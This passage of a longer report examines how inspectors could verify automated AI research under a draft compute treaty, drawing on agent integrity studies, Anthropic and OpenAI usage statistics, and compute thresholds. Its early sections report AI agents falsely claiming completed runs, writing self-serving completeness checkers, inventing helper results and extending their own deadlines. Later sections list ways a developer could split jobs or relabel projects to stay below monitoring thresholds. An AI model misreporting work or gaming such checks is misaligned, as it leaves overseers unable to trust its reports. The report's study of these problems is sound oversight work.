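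None of the 135 submissions met every condition, and 114 failed the integrity checklist. In 90 of them, the paper did not match its code or the agreed procedure. In 85, reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence, and in 68 the agent falsely claimed to have completed some work. The newer models made such claims much less often. Claude Opus 4.8 made them in nine of its 15 submissions, compared with two for Claude Opus 5.5 and one for GPT-6 Astra.

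The researchers also read 64 transcripts by hand. In 58, they found an agent being too lenient when it checked its own work, often by treating a narrow check as proof that it had finished a broader task. In one example, Claude Opus 4.8 had to compare five methods of choosing where to take the next measurement in an experiment. The task required ten repeats of each method on each of five test functions. Every repeat was supposed to use a different *seed*, the number that sets a program's random choices.

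Late in the run, the agent used a command to count its result files. The output included "grid:1 random:10", meaning one file for the grid method and ten for the random method. Two steps later the agent wrote "Logs are complete for the headline", and added that all five methods had ten seeds.

The file count is a recorded result that contradicts the agent's statement, but it doesn't show why the agent ran the grid method only once. Almost 1,300 steps earlier, the agent had noted in a script that the grid method is deterministic, so every repeat would give the same answer. The most likely explanation is that the agent took a reasonable shortcut and later summarised it carelessly. Lee and colleagues write that the case is not evidence of invented runs, but they still count it as a failure because the task asked for ten repeats. The agent later put the same false claim into its own log of attempts,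 so someone who had only that file would have read a clear and specific but wrong account.

A program that checks for completeness can be wrong in a similar way. Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings, but its launch script included them at only one. The agent then wrote a checker that took its list of expected runs from the launch script, so it reported "41/41" runs complete although four planned runs had never started. A reader had to compare the launches with the original plan to find the gap.

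Agents often failed to keep records even when the task required them. In 128 of the 135 submissions, the agent omitted or inadequately completed required files, such as a dated plan written before the main runs or a training log for each seed. Transcripts that a scaffold writes automatically are less likely to be missing, since the agent does not have to produce them. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), which labels 800 research runs using a list of 45 failure patterns, recommends grading the files from a run alongside the final report. It argues that a grader who sees only the end result will systematically miss some failures.

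Kirgis and colleagues read the raw model calls and all the code from their Opus 4.8 runs and saw no significant attempt to misrepresent results, which seems to conflict with the high rate of false claims. In five cases, a helper agent invented or misreported a result, but the main agent had been told to double-check the helpers' work and caught every one. Those instructions may explain part of the difference, but the studies' definitions probably explain more. Kirgis and colleagues were looking for agents that hid or distorted results to make a paper more convincing, which would not cover the grid example, whereas Lee and colleagues count any false claim, regardless of the reason for it.

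An agreement that penalised false records would have to specify whether an inspector must prove deception or only that a claim is false. Proving that a claim is false is usually much easier, because the inspector only has to compare it with the recorded actions, whereas proving deception requires inferring a purpose.

### How often the readers were right

The largest counts in these studies depend on a model's reading of long logs. The researchers measured how reliable that reading was, but only in part:

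| Study | Reader | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kapoor and colleagues | GPT-5 | Correct flags about following instructions, web research (49 checked) | 87% |
| Kapoor and colleagues | GPT-5 | Correct flags about following instructions, customer service (36 checked) | 94% |
| Kapoor and colleagues | GPT-5 | Correct flags about agents checking their own work, CORE-Bench (31 checked) | 100% |
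| Lee and colleagues | GPT-6 Astra | Same verdict on integrity in all four readings (52 submissions) | 86.5% |
| Lee and colleagues | Claude Opus 5.5 | Same verdict on integrity in all four readings (52 submissions) | 69.2% |
| Lee and colleagues | GPT-6 Astra | Agreement with scientists about major weaknesses that the checklists covered | 83% |
| Kirgis and colleagues | People, with AI help | Not measured | – |

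The figures for GPT-5 measure precision, the share of flags that were correct, which does not account for missed cases. If 100 transcripts showed cheating and a model flagged 50 of them and nothing else, its precision would be 100% even though it had missed half. Kapoor and colleagues did not measure misses, because finding them would have meant searching long transcripts without flags as a guide. They also did not report precision for the flags about cheating. An inspector looking for banned research would probably worry more about misses than false alarms, since people can recheck a flagged transcript but may never open one that the model did not flag.

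Lee and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra grade every submission four times and used the majority verdict on each item. Claude Opus 5.5 graded individual items more consistently, but its verdicts on whole submissions varied more. One failed item fails the whole submission, so a single changed answer can reverse the result. Verdicts under a treaty that treated any irregularity as a violation would be unstable for the same reason.

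A consistent judge can still be wrong, so the researchers compared GPT-6 Astra's grades with the opinions of the scientists whose papers the agents had followed up. The judge matched all 41 of the scientists' assessments of whether a paper had achieved its goal. Agreement was 64% on the comments about scientific quality and impact that the checklists covered. The scientists had received only the finished papers, so the comparison provides little evidence of how well the judge spots a false claim by checking it against code and logs, which is closer to what an inspector would need. GPT-6 Astra also graded its own submissions, and these had the best results for integrity.

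The judge's speed is less of a problem than its accuracy. It graded the 135 submissions in 63 hours, while the agents took 1,943 hours to produce them.

Kirgis and colleagues warn that log analysis involves discretion and that they may have noticed the failures they expected more readily than others. They also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into runaway superintelligence, which could bias their reading. They published logs so that others could check that reading, but withheld the detailed ones for one project because the human paper behind it was still unpublished. A company protecting trade secrets would have stronger reasons to withhold logs.

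The readers on all three teams began with the task description, as did ResearchGym's auditing agent. If a developer's instructions were vague or misleading, an inspector might have to work out the project's aim from its logs alone.

Finally, a reader may correctly identify an error but not know whether it changed the outcome. Kapoor and colleagues could not tell whether agents would have succeeded without the errors they found. To find out, they would have had to save the state of the agent and its machine at each error, correct the error and rerun the agent from that point, which they did not have the resources to do. An inspector who wanted to run this kind of test would need saved copies of the sandbox as well as the transcript.

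## How Anthropic and OpenAI measure their own agents' research

A developer can also turn the records of many agents into statistics. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude, its family of models, had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. OpenAI estimated in November that agents had completed 46% of certain research tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March. Each task would take a person two to four hours. An inspector could use such figures to learn about far more activity than anyone could read through, but the developer chose which records to count, how to sort them and which model would judge them.

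Outsiders can't get the same information by testing finished models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that measuring the speedup requires evidence from inside the companies. CRUX graded agents that it ran itself, so its results provide little evidence of how much work agents do at an AI developer.

### Claude's share of the work

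An earlier Anthropic risk report relied partly on a survey of how employees used the company's models. METR (2026), a research group that tests how well models handle long tasks, reviewed the report and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR criticised the sample size and the detail and framing of the questions, and noted that in its own earlier research it had found it hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

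Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three measures instead: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee the agents' actions, and how the company divides its computing power. The 26% figure comes from the first measure. Anthropic's own models rated the work. Claude worked under human supervision, so "led" does not mean it worked alone.

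Using a model as the rater is partly a necessity, because people could rate only a small sample of the research a company's agents produce. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their Claude agents produced.

Any share of this kind depends on the unit used to measure the work. Suppose a researcher spends a month choosing a new training method, and agents then run 99 small experiments to tune it. Agents led 99% of the project by number of tasks, but their share could be close to zero if the work is weighted by hours of human effort or by importance to the final result. To reproduce Anthropic's figure, an outsider would need the full list of work from which the rated items came, the rule for weighting them, the instructions to the rater and the same version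 of the model. They would also want people to rate some of the same items independently.

The low February figure offers some protection against one kind of error. If *s* is the true share that Claude led, *t* the fraction of that work the rater recognises, and *f* the fraction of other work that it wrongly credits to Claude, the measured share is

$$m = s\,t + (1-s)\,f.$$

In February, *m* was below 1%, so *f* must have been about 1% or less. If the same rater applied the same rule in August and was no more likely to make this mistake, false credit could account for only about one percentage point of the 26%, and most of the rise would be real. But *f* could have grown because agents began to write longer and more confident accounts of work that people had directed, or because Anthropic changed the rater. To rule that out, an outsider would need to rerate both months with the same model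 and compare a sample from each with human judgements.

### How OpenAI scores a delegated task

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) explains how the company judges its agents' success. An "agentic classifier", a model that can take several steps to reach a judgment, examines tasks that researchers gave to coding agents. OpenAI groups the tasks by the estimated time a person would need, as a proxy for difficulty. It keeps only tasks for which it can find a "ground truth outcome", meaning some evidence of whether the agent succeeded, and excludes cases where the classifier was uncertain. The chart of success rates also omits any point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

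OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* post (2026), subtitled "The jagged frontier", contains the 46% estimate. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the rate for tasks of four to eight hours rose over the same period from 13% to 35%. The task bands again rest on estimated human effort. If OpenAI also kept its September rule for uncertain outcomes, the published rate is

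$$\frac{S}{S+F},$$

where *S* is the number of tasks completed unaided and *F* is the number of other tasks with a clear outcome. With *U* uncertain tasks included, the true rate could be anywhere from S/(S+F+U) to (S+U)/(S+F+U). Suppose researchers delegated 1,000 tasks and 300 had no clear outcome. If agents completed 322 of the other 700 unaided, the published rate would be 46%, but the rate for all 1,000 could be as low as 32% or as high as 62%. These counts are invented. An outsider would need the real value of *U* for each month, because a change in which tasks have clear outcomes could move the rate even if the agents got no better.

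Deciding whether an agent worked "unaided" also requires judgement. OpenAI reported in September that people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks from the previous six months. Correcting the agent's choice of dataset is clearly help, but telling it only to "continue" is a borderline case. A researcher might also fix a file without messaging the agent, which the conversation would not show but a file history or operating-system trace might.

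The average also hides large differences between kinds of work. OpenAI's November estimates range from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models to users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, describes the 25% figure as agents failing 75% of such tasks, but that 75% may include tasks an agent finished with some human help.

Because the rates differ so much, the average can change when researchers delegate a different mix of work. If a company's agents did only these two kinds of work, with fixed success rates of 79% for monitoring and 25% for the other, an increase in monitoring from 30% to 50% of tasks would raise the average from 41% to 52% without any improvement in the agents. OpenAI's September post reports notable growth in the use of agents to monitor runs, which may have contributed to OpenAI's rise. But the post also describes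 researchers delegating longer and higher-level tasks, which would tend to lower the rate, although sorting tasks by estimated time corrects for some of this. An outsider would need monthly success rates and task counts for each kind of work to separate the effect of better agents from that of a different mix of work.

The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) makes clear that the 46% refers to delegated tasks. Researchers probably don't delegate many tasks they expect an agent to fail, so the figure doesn't measure how much of OpenAI's research agents do and can't be compared with Anthropic's 26%. If a laboratory gave its agents only one task all month and they completed it, the laboratory would score 100% on OpenAI's measure and close to zero on Anthropic's.

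### Money and working time

Spending is easier to measure than success. In mid-August, OpenAI's median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day, and the researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. The November post put the median at $2,400 a day. Udinmwen reports that top users reached $23,000 a day. These amounts are based on API prices, which outside customers pay to use the models from their own programs, so they don't show what the work cost OpenAI. OpenAI also counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

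An outsider could recalculate the median without reading any prompts, using token counts for each person and model, a staff list and the price list. Even OpenTelemetry's default fields would be enough. But spending is weak evidence of research, as Kirgis and colleagues found with the agent that used up its budget early. Spending may also rise because a new model costs more per token. Willison (2026) noticed that OpenAI's median climbed steeply from late July and guessed that employees had gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, the dollar figures alone can't show how much of the increase came from extra work rather than higher prices.

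Both companies also compare agents' working time with people's. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting eight hours as a day. Wilmers and colleagues found that by August, interactive agent hours at Anthropic outnumbered employees' hours six to one. Anthropic's figure covers interactive agents and employees across the company, while OpenAI's covers total agent running time in research, so the two ratios don't show that Anthropic had automated twice as much research.

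Whether OpenAI counts the time its agents spend waiting for jobs could matter more than either difference. If it does, and its agents waited 87% of the time, as those of Zhou and colleagues did, 3.1 agent-workdays would contain about 0.4 workdays of activity.

| Figure | What it rests on | What an outsider would need |
|---|---|---|
| Claude led 26% of AI research and development (Anthropic, August) | Ratings of internal work by Anthropic's models | The full list of work, the weighting rule, the rater and its instructions, human ratings of a sample |
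| Agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks unaided (OpenAI, October) | Delegated tasks, grouped by estimated human time | Transcripts, files and job results, the time estimates, the cases left out |
| Median use of $2,400 a day (OpenAI, November) | Use of AI, valued at API prices | Token counts by person and model, a staff list, prices |
| 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday (OpenAI, August) | Agent running time and human working time | Start and stop times for all agents, the rule for waiting, staff hours |

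### How a measure ages

The records behind a measure can stop covering the activity it was meant to track. In the June edition of its Economic Index, a regular study of how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) wrote that chat transcripts "no longer fully capture" how people use AI. In response, it began sampling often enough to follow use by the hour and added a classifier that labels what each conversation produces. It also published separate results for chat, for its Cowork product and for programs that call its models directly. Anthropic acknowledged that it had previously lacked visibility into Claude's effects outside user sessions.

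The old measure became misleading without anyone having to falsify or delete a transcript, because people moved some of their work elsewhere. OpenAI reports that its own employees were also switching from chatbots to agents as their main way of using AI. In research, median use of its Codex agent was 56 times higher in June 2026 than in November 2025. If an agreement in 2025 had required OpenAI to report chatbot conversations, it could have missed most of this growth.

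Measures of agent use could become outdated in the same way. OpenAI says that its figures cover "most, but not all" use of coding agents because the tools change so quickly. If researchers adopt a tool that the count leaves out, measured use may fall while real use rises. When the company adds the tool to the count, measured use will jump even though nobody has changed how they work. An inspector could correct for this by asking the developer for a dated list of the tools counted, and for both the old and new counts for a period after each change to the list.

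Categories of research work can also become less informative over time. OpenAI sorts its agents' output with a scheme from the research group Epoch AI, which divides AI research into deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Between January and August, output grew in every category, but high-level planning remained a very small share of the tokens. That is some evidence that people were still setting the direction, as OpenAI says they were. But agents could take over most of the planning without it ever becoming a large share of tokens, because a decision to switch research programmes might take one paragraph, while the code to carry it out takes thousands of lines. The estimates of human time may also become less reliable, because fewer people will have recently done these tasks by hand.

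### What disclosure is worth

*OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) calls OpenAI's September disclosure "unusually granular". The disclosure is useful to an inspector partly because it shows what OpenAI can measure. OpenAI can sort agent tasks by type, estimated difficulty, outcome and human intervention, so it could not easily claim later that such an analysis was impossible. Published methods also make it easier to notice when a company changes a definition. OpenAI included some unflattering results, such as the frequent need for human intervention, though this doesn't show that it selected results neutrally.

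An outside team with access can test a developer's account, but may not be able to publish its strongest evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether AI was speeding up the company's progress. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team spent 11 weeks on the assessment and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice the previous pace. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models.

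METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's description of the data Anthropic provided, which included training metrics, computing figures, benchmark scores for internal models and the company's own analyses of how much AI speeds up its work. These data could support or weaken the claim that progress had accelerated, but METR could not use them to confirm that Claude led 26% of the work without also checking the rated items.

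Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it contained confidential information that could help other AI developers. METR had negotiated the right to say when redactions affected its findings, so readers know that the public argument is incomplete. Even with access to the redacted material, researchers at METR and Anthropic remained uncertain, because much of it had several plausible interpretations.

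An agreement to restrict automated research would give a developer a strong reason to understate what its agents do, which a company trying to impress investors or warn the public has little reason to do. The developer could tell the rater to count a project as led by a person whenever an employee approves the plan. It could also leave a new scaffold out of the count, or split a long task into short ones that fall below a reporting threshold. Every transcript could still be complete and unaltered, so an inspector would need to fix the definitions in advance and apply them to the original records with a rater that the developer did not choose.

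OpenAI's computing figures show why it matters to break down usage by model. On August 7, the company moved its Astra model into more secure research environments after early evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the GPUs allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop. These percentages imply that the total fell by only about 2%, so an inspector who saw only the total would have missed the shift. The breakdown reveals it, but is only as accurate as the model labels that OpenAI attached to the jobs.

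## Research on ordinary processors and in small jobs

OpenAI's GPU figures could show a shift from one model to another, but they cover only work that uses GPUs. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) describes AI agents that chose their own research questions, analysed public data and wrote five papers. All the local computing ran on one MacBook Pro with no separate GPU, while the language models ran remotely as hosted services.

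### A research project on one laptop

A person approved the instructions for each run and then gave no research advice. The research agent was OpenAI's Codex running GPT-6.1 Sol. It had 12 hours to produce a first draft and could run two experiments at a time, each for up to 30 minutes. GPT-6 Astra criticised its five best questions, and Claude Opus 5.5 later reran the analysis and reviewed the draft. The research agent worked for 6.5 to 11.7 hours on each draft, not counting time spent waiting for its usage limit to reset.

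The five papers cover subjects such as tree cover, wetlands and crop diversity, and none is about AI. The agents' instructions largely determined the subject. In earlier development runs, when the instructions named computer science as the field, agents studied the editing tools of coding agents and asked whether language-model agents check their work less when the results support their hypothesis. Fujimura then removed the field and added a sentence suggesting societal problems, and 14 of the next run's 15 candidate questions concerned such problems. Other parts of the instructions changed at the same time, so the new sentence may not explain the whole shift. Even so, an inspector should ask for every dated version of an agent's standing instructions, because changing a sentence or two might turn a permitted project into a restricted one.

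The research agent kept append-only records. It saved each plan before running the experiments that relied on it, and recorded which questions it rejected and why. It also logged every message it received, the evidence for each claim and each call to the critic. A single command regenerated the numbers, tables and figures in the paper without calling a model. Few of the systems described so far keep such direct evidence of why the work was done, because most start with a task that a person has already chosen.

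The reviewer could check the plans against the papers. In the last run, the agent had planned to repeat its analysis with shuffled data and written a rule for how to qualify its claim if the shuffled data did as well as the real data. The shuffled data did do as well, but the draft's abstract left out the qualification. The agent corrected the abstract after the review.

The records also contained errors. In three runs, after Codex condensed a long conversation, the agent mistook an old message telling it to resume for a new one and extended its own deadline by up to 260 seconds. Fujimura took all the times in the paper from separate records kept by a management agent. An append-only record preserves false entries too. Whoever controls the laptop could rebuild the whole history, so an inspector would be safer holding an early copy of it, or at least a hash.

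Other logs of the same project would have held different evidence:

| Log | What it would have held |
|---|---|
| The agent's run records | Plans, rejected questions, claims with their evidence, calls to the critic |
| Transcript kept by the coding agent | Commands, file edits, web searches, results, commentary |
| Operating-system trace of the laptop | Programs started, files opened, connections to the model services |
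| Request logs at OpenAI and Anthropic | The text that each account sent to the models, and the replies |
| Accelerator-level logging in the model providers' data centers | Ordinary inference, mixed with other customers' requests |

Inference means running a trained model. A data-center chip often serves many customers at once, so its power and memory readings would not distinguish a request about wetlands from a request for a recipe.

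The providers' request logs could hold much more, because a scaffold sends the results of each command back to the model. Scher's list of possible ways to detect restricted research includes software that classifies this text. But users might disguise their work, and inference needs so few chips that inspectors would have to monitor almost every relevant cluster. A developer that runs its own model also controls the request logs.

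### What agents do on the CPU

A research agent does most kinds of work on a CPU. It downloads papers, extracts their text and edits code. It cleans data and splits it into training and test sets. It tests programs on a few examples, calculates statistics from finished runs and draws charts. It also sends text to hosted models and waits for the replies.

Engineers have begun to measure how long this work takes. Raj, Kundu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution*, timed five kinds of agent on two machines. Both had powerful CPUs, but the second had a faster GPU, an NVIDIA H200 instead of an RTX Pro 6000. The researchers ran each task five times with models of up to 32 billion parameters, which they hosted on the machines themselves. For four of the agents, they reported how much of the total time went to the main CPU step:

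| Task | CPU step | Share of time, RTX Pro 6000 | Share of time, H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions from a 115 GB document collection | Searching the documents | 81–83% | Up to 89% |
| Solving coding problems | Running shell commands and Python | 25–38% | Up to 65% |
| Answering questions from web pages | Condensing the pages | 48–55% | 40–45% |
| Chemistry with large molecules | Calculating molecular shapes | 85% | 88% |

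The fifth agent solved mathematics problems with an online calculator, and running the model took 88% of the time on the first machine and 77% on the second. The faster GPU shortened the model's running time, so the CPU's share of the total grew in most of the tasks. As accelerators improve, agents might therefore spend a larger share of their running time without using them.

These shares measure elapsed time, not how hard the CPU worked, and none of the tasks was AI research. An agent that launches training jobs could divide its time very differently. The agents that Zhou and colleagues studied, for example, mostly waited for jobs, many of which ran on accelerators. *CPU Micro-Architectural Characteristic Sensitivity Study on CPU-Side Agentic Task Latency* (2026) argues that current benchmarks do not describe well how work alternates between CPU and GPU. It tests how the CPU's design affects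 an agent's speed, so its results would not show an inspector how much research happens on the CPU.

If one agent had a GPU to itself, the CPU steps would appear in the GPU's log as pauses. An inspector could see that something had happened between two model calls, but could not distinguish searching the literature from preparing training data. On a shared server, other customers' requests might fill those pauses. Host-level tracing could recover some of the missing detail.

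The draft treaty might widen this gap. Scher and colleagues want countries to keep AI chips out of facilities that house unrelated ordinary computers. They compare this to a rule in START I, the 1991 US–Soviet arms treaty, against keeping long-range missiles at space-launch sites. Separating the hardware would make the chips easier to monitor, but it could leave much of the CPU work in buildings that inspectors have no right to enter routinely.

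### Experiments that take five minutes

Some research needs an accelerator only briefly. The Karpathy loop from the warm-up example is the best-known case. Karpathy (2026) published it as *autoresearch*, a small code repository with three main files. `prepare.py` downloads the data and scores the model, and nobody changes it during the research. The agent may rewrite any part of `train.py`, including the model's design. `program.md` contains the agent's instructions, which a person writes and revises.

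The five-minute limit allows about 12 experiments an hour, or 100 overnight. The program needs one NVIDIA GPU, and Karpathy tested it on an H100, a data-center chip. He suggests ways to shrink the experiment for a laptop, such as training on simple children's stories and halving the number of layers in the model. Other programmers have adapted the code for smaller computers.

The loop logs each change the agent tried, along with the code version, the score, the memory used, a short description and whether the agent kept the change. But the only stated goal is a lower score, so the purpose of each change is much clearer from the log than the purpose of the project.

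*The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Karpathy's agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that improved training. Together, the changes cut the training time of a larger but still fairly small model by 11%. At five minutes each, 700 experiments would have taken 58 hours on one GPU, which is more than two days. Some may have crashed early or run in parallel, or the figures may be rounded, and the experiment log could show which.

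Each run uses very little computing by the standards of AI developers. The draft treaty rates an H100 at 989 trillion operations a second, or about 10<sup>15</sup>. Training never reaches the full rate, so suppose it reaches 40%. A five-minute run then uses

$$300 \times 0.4 \times 10^{15} = 1.2 \times 10^{17}$$

operations. It would take roughly 8,300 such runs to reach 10<sup>21</sup>, or 29 days on one H100. The 40% is an assumption, but an inspector with the program's output could replace it. The task text in *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* tells the agent to collect the actual percentage after each run.

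Other automated research systems work on a similar scale. *AutoScientists* (2026) reports 75 experiments with the same five-minute limit on one H100, from which the agents kept seven improvements. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) includes ten-minute trials on eight H100s. In *Auto-Research Arena* (2026), an entire search for a smaller model takes 20 GPU-hours on A100s, older chips about a third as fast as the H100. Du and colleagues gave their agents an H100 for 12 hours in experiments with a 4-billion-parameter model.

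| Work | Operations at 40% use | How many would reach 10<sup>22</sup> |
|---|---|---|
| One five-minute run, Karpathy | 1.2 × 10<sup>17</sup> | 83,000 |
| One ten-minute trial, *Auto Research with Specialist Agents* | 1.9 × 10<sup>18</sup> | 5,200 |
| All 75 experiments, *AutoScientists* | 9 × 10<sup>18</sup> | 1,100 |
| One 20-GPU-hour search, *Auto-Research Arena* | 9 × 10<sup>18</sup> | 1,100 |
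| One 12-hour session, Du and colleagues | 1.7 × 10<sup>19</sup> | 580 |
| 700 five-minute runs, Kahn | 8.4 × 10<sup>19</sup> | 120 |

The last column uses the draft treaty's monitoring threshold. Countries could conduct runs below this threshold without reporting them or asking for approval. None of the projects in the table comes close to it, even with all of a project's experiments added together.

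### How much computing past discoveries needed

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) tested whether small experiments produce only minor improvements by listing 36 innovations used to train two open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, Barnett estimated from the original paper the total operations in the experiments and the speed of the hardware.

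About half of the innovations would have been possible with no more hardware than eight H100s. About half would also have needed no more computation than training GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Scher puts GPT-2's training at around 10<sup>21</sup> operations, the same as the 8,300 five-minute runs. Eight H100s at 40% utilization could perform that many in under four days.

Some of the innovations are fundamental. The experiments in the paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, used about 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations, as many as about 330 of Karpathy's runs. The experiments for byte-pair encoding, a common way to split text into tokens, used as much computing as 75 runs, and those for FlashAttention, a faster way to do one of the transformer's main calculations, used as much as about 5,200. These comparisons cover only the amount of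 computing, so they don't show that an agent could have invented the transformer in 330 five-minute experiments.

Barnett counted only what researchers published, so the estimates leave out many failed attempts. Karpathy's agent needed 35 experiments for each useful change, and the agents in *AutoScientists* needed about 11. At those rates, failures multiply the compute needed for a discovery, but the total remains tiny when each attempt uses so little. The changes these agents found were also much more modest than the transformer. Barnett's list also leaves out innovations used only in closed models and those that improve a model after its initial training.

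The draft treaty allows twice as much unmonitored hardware as Barnett's limit of eight H100s. It would move clusters above 16 *H100-equivalents*, a unit equal to the speed of one H100, into declared facilities. Smaller clusters could stay where they were, as long as nobody combined them into a larger one. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, far more than most individuals could spend but little for a company or a government.

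Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10<sup>22</sup> operations. That is correct if the chips run at nearly full speed, but at 40% of full speed they would take about 18 days.

The treaty's definition of a training run determines whether many small jobs could add up to one monitored run. The definition includes "large-scale hyperparameter searches that update parameters". Hyperparameters are settings that a researcher chooses before training, such as the length of the warm-up. If an agent's whole campaign counted as one search, it would cross the monitoring threshold after 83,000 five-minute runs. Those runs would take more than nine months on one H100, but a developer with 1,000 H100s could finish them in seven hours.

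The treaty would cover that developer's chips, and the chips' logs could record 83,000 short bursts of training. To decide whether the bursts belonged to one search, an inspector would need to know why the developer launched them. The orchestrator's journal and the links between models could provide evidence of the reason, if the developer kept them accurately. But a developer that wanted to stay below the threshold could give each batch a different project name.

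### Missing work and ambiguous work

CPU work and small training jobs cause different problems for an inspector. When an agent reads papers or prepares data, there is no accelerator activity to record, so more frequent or precise measurements at the chip would not help. Evidence has to come from scaffold records, the operating system or the people involved.

A small training job on a monitored accelerator leaves a record, and an inspector may be able to recognise it as training. That would be enough if an agreement banned all new training. Scher expects most realistic restrictions to be harder to enforce this way, because inspectors would have to tell permitted experiments from prohibited ones. One improvement in *AutoScientists* reduced a model from eight layers to seven, which made it 8% smaller and allowed 14.4% more training steps in the same time. The chip's readings might change slightly,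 but a company building a cheap spam filter could make the same change.

Total chip use can also hide differences between searches. *Auto-Research Arena* compares four searches with the same budget of 20 GPU-hours. One tested 60 candidate models for 20 minutes each, while another tested 12 for 100 minutes each. The first found a model with about 123,000 parameters that just met the required score, and the second found one with 7.9 million that scored much better. An inspector who saw only total GPU-hours could not tell the searches apart. Readings taken every second would probably show when each training run began and ended, but not which design it tested or what score it achieved.

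If the job runs on a small cluster outside the monitoring system, the inspector has no chip log, so better classification of chip activity would not help. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of around eight H100s in the world, though the paper does not study the question in detail. For declared chips, an inspector could try to match each recorded launch to metered chip use, but a match would confirm only that a job ran, not what it was for.

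### Testing ideas at larger scale

Developers cannot rely on small experiments alone. Scher cites industry researchers who report that many ideas work well in small tests but fail at larger scale. Scher also cites a 2025 study by Gundlach and colleagues, which found that the benefits of several of the most important innovations depend on the scale of training. Testing whether an idea will improve a frontier model therefore requires larger runs, which are easier to detect. Karpathy, quoted by Kahn, expects AI developers to have groups of agents tune small models and then promote the best ideas "to increasingly larger scales".

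Under the draft treaty, a country must report any run above 10<sup>22</sup> operations in advance and provide the training code and data. Inspectors from the United States and China must be present at the site and approve the run in writing. The run may use only techniques on an approved list. A developer could discover a new method in thousands of unmonitored experiments, but could use it in a large run only by revealing or disguising it.

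However, inspectors can find a new method in the training code only after the research has happened, and by then the developer may have shared the results. Scher also notes that reviewing code on monitored chips cannot stop a secret data center from both discovering a method and using it.

Researchers could also run much larger tests below the threshold. Sixteen H100s at 40% use could perform 1.2 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations in just over two days, 10,000 times as many as one of Karpathy's runs, and the treaty would not require anyone to report it. An idea that kept working across that range would be much more convincing than one tested for five minutes. It might still fail at the frontier, since Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-V3 took 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, about 2,500 times as many as the two-day run.

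Research may also be moving towards larger experiments. Barnett found that the number of operations used to develop an innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year, excluding innovations that needed almost no computing. If the trend continued, the median would reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations in 2028, the level at which the draft treaty would ban a single training run. This would make research easier to detect, but the trend comes from years when leading developers had plenty of chips. Barnett expects researchers with fewer chips to run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones sooner and look for ideas that need less computing. Agents that can run 100 experiments overnight would suit that approach.

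Some innovations need many chips but almost no training. Nine of Barnett's 36 innovations used a negligible number of operations, often because they were faster ways of doing mathematically identical calculations. One of them, ZeRO, spreads the memory needed for training across many chips. Its developers used hardware equal to about 50 H100s. A limit on operations would miss this kind of work, but the treaty's limit of 16 H100-equivalents would bring a cluster of that size under monitoring.

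Research on scaffolds and prompts may never need a training run. Agents can test new instructions from a laptop by calling a hosted model, and records from the accelerators would show only more inference. The draft treaty's definition of the methods used to create frontier models excludes techniques that leave a trained model's parameters unchanged, and gives prompting as an example. If a later agreement also restricted research on these techniques, inspectors would have to rely heavily on transcripts and request logs to find it.

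## What programs do after a tool call starts them

Research agents do much of their work by writing and running programs, whose activity appears in the transcript only if they print it.

An agent might run `python build_data.py` to prepare training data. The script downloads 50,000 mathematics problems, starts eight worker processes that ask a second model to rewrite them, saves the results and prints "Done". *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) lists what OpenClaw, the scaffold CRUX used, records for a shell command: its arguments, the returned text, an error flag and a timestamp, and sometimes the duration and an exit code. The transcript would therefore contain the command and its output, "Done". If the agent wrote the script itself, the transcript would also include the code, but a reader couldn't tell from the code alone what happened when it ran. A download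 may have failed, or the script may have fetched more code from the internet and run it.

*AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a real run in which an agent had to find the invented entries in a bibliography. The agent ran a few lines of Python to look up seven titles in Crossref, a database of publications. This appears in the transcript as one action, but the operating system's record contains 35 connections to Crossref. The agent then ran a ready-made script for searching Google Scholar, which failed because the machine lacked a software package. The operating system's record confirms that this script never contacted a website.

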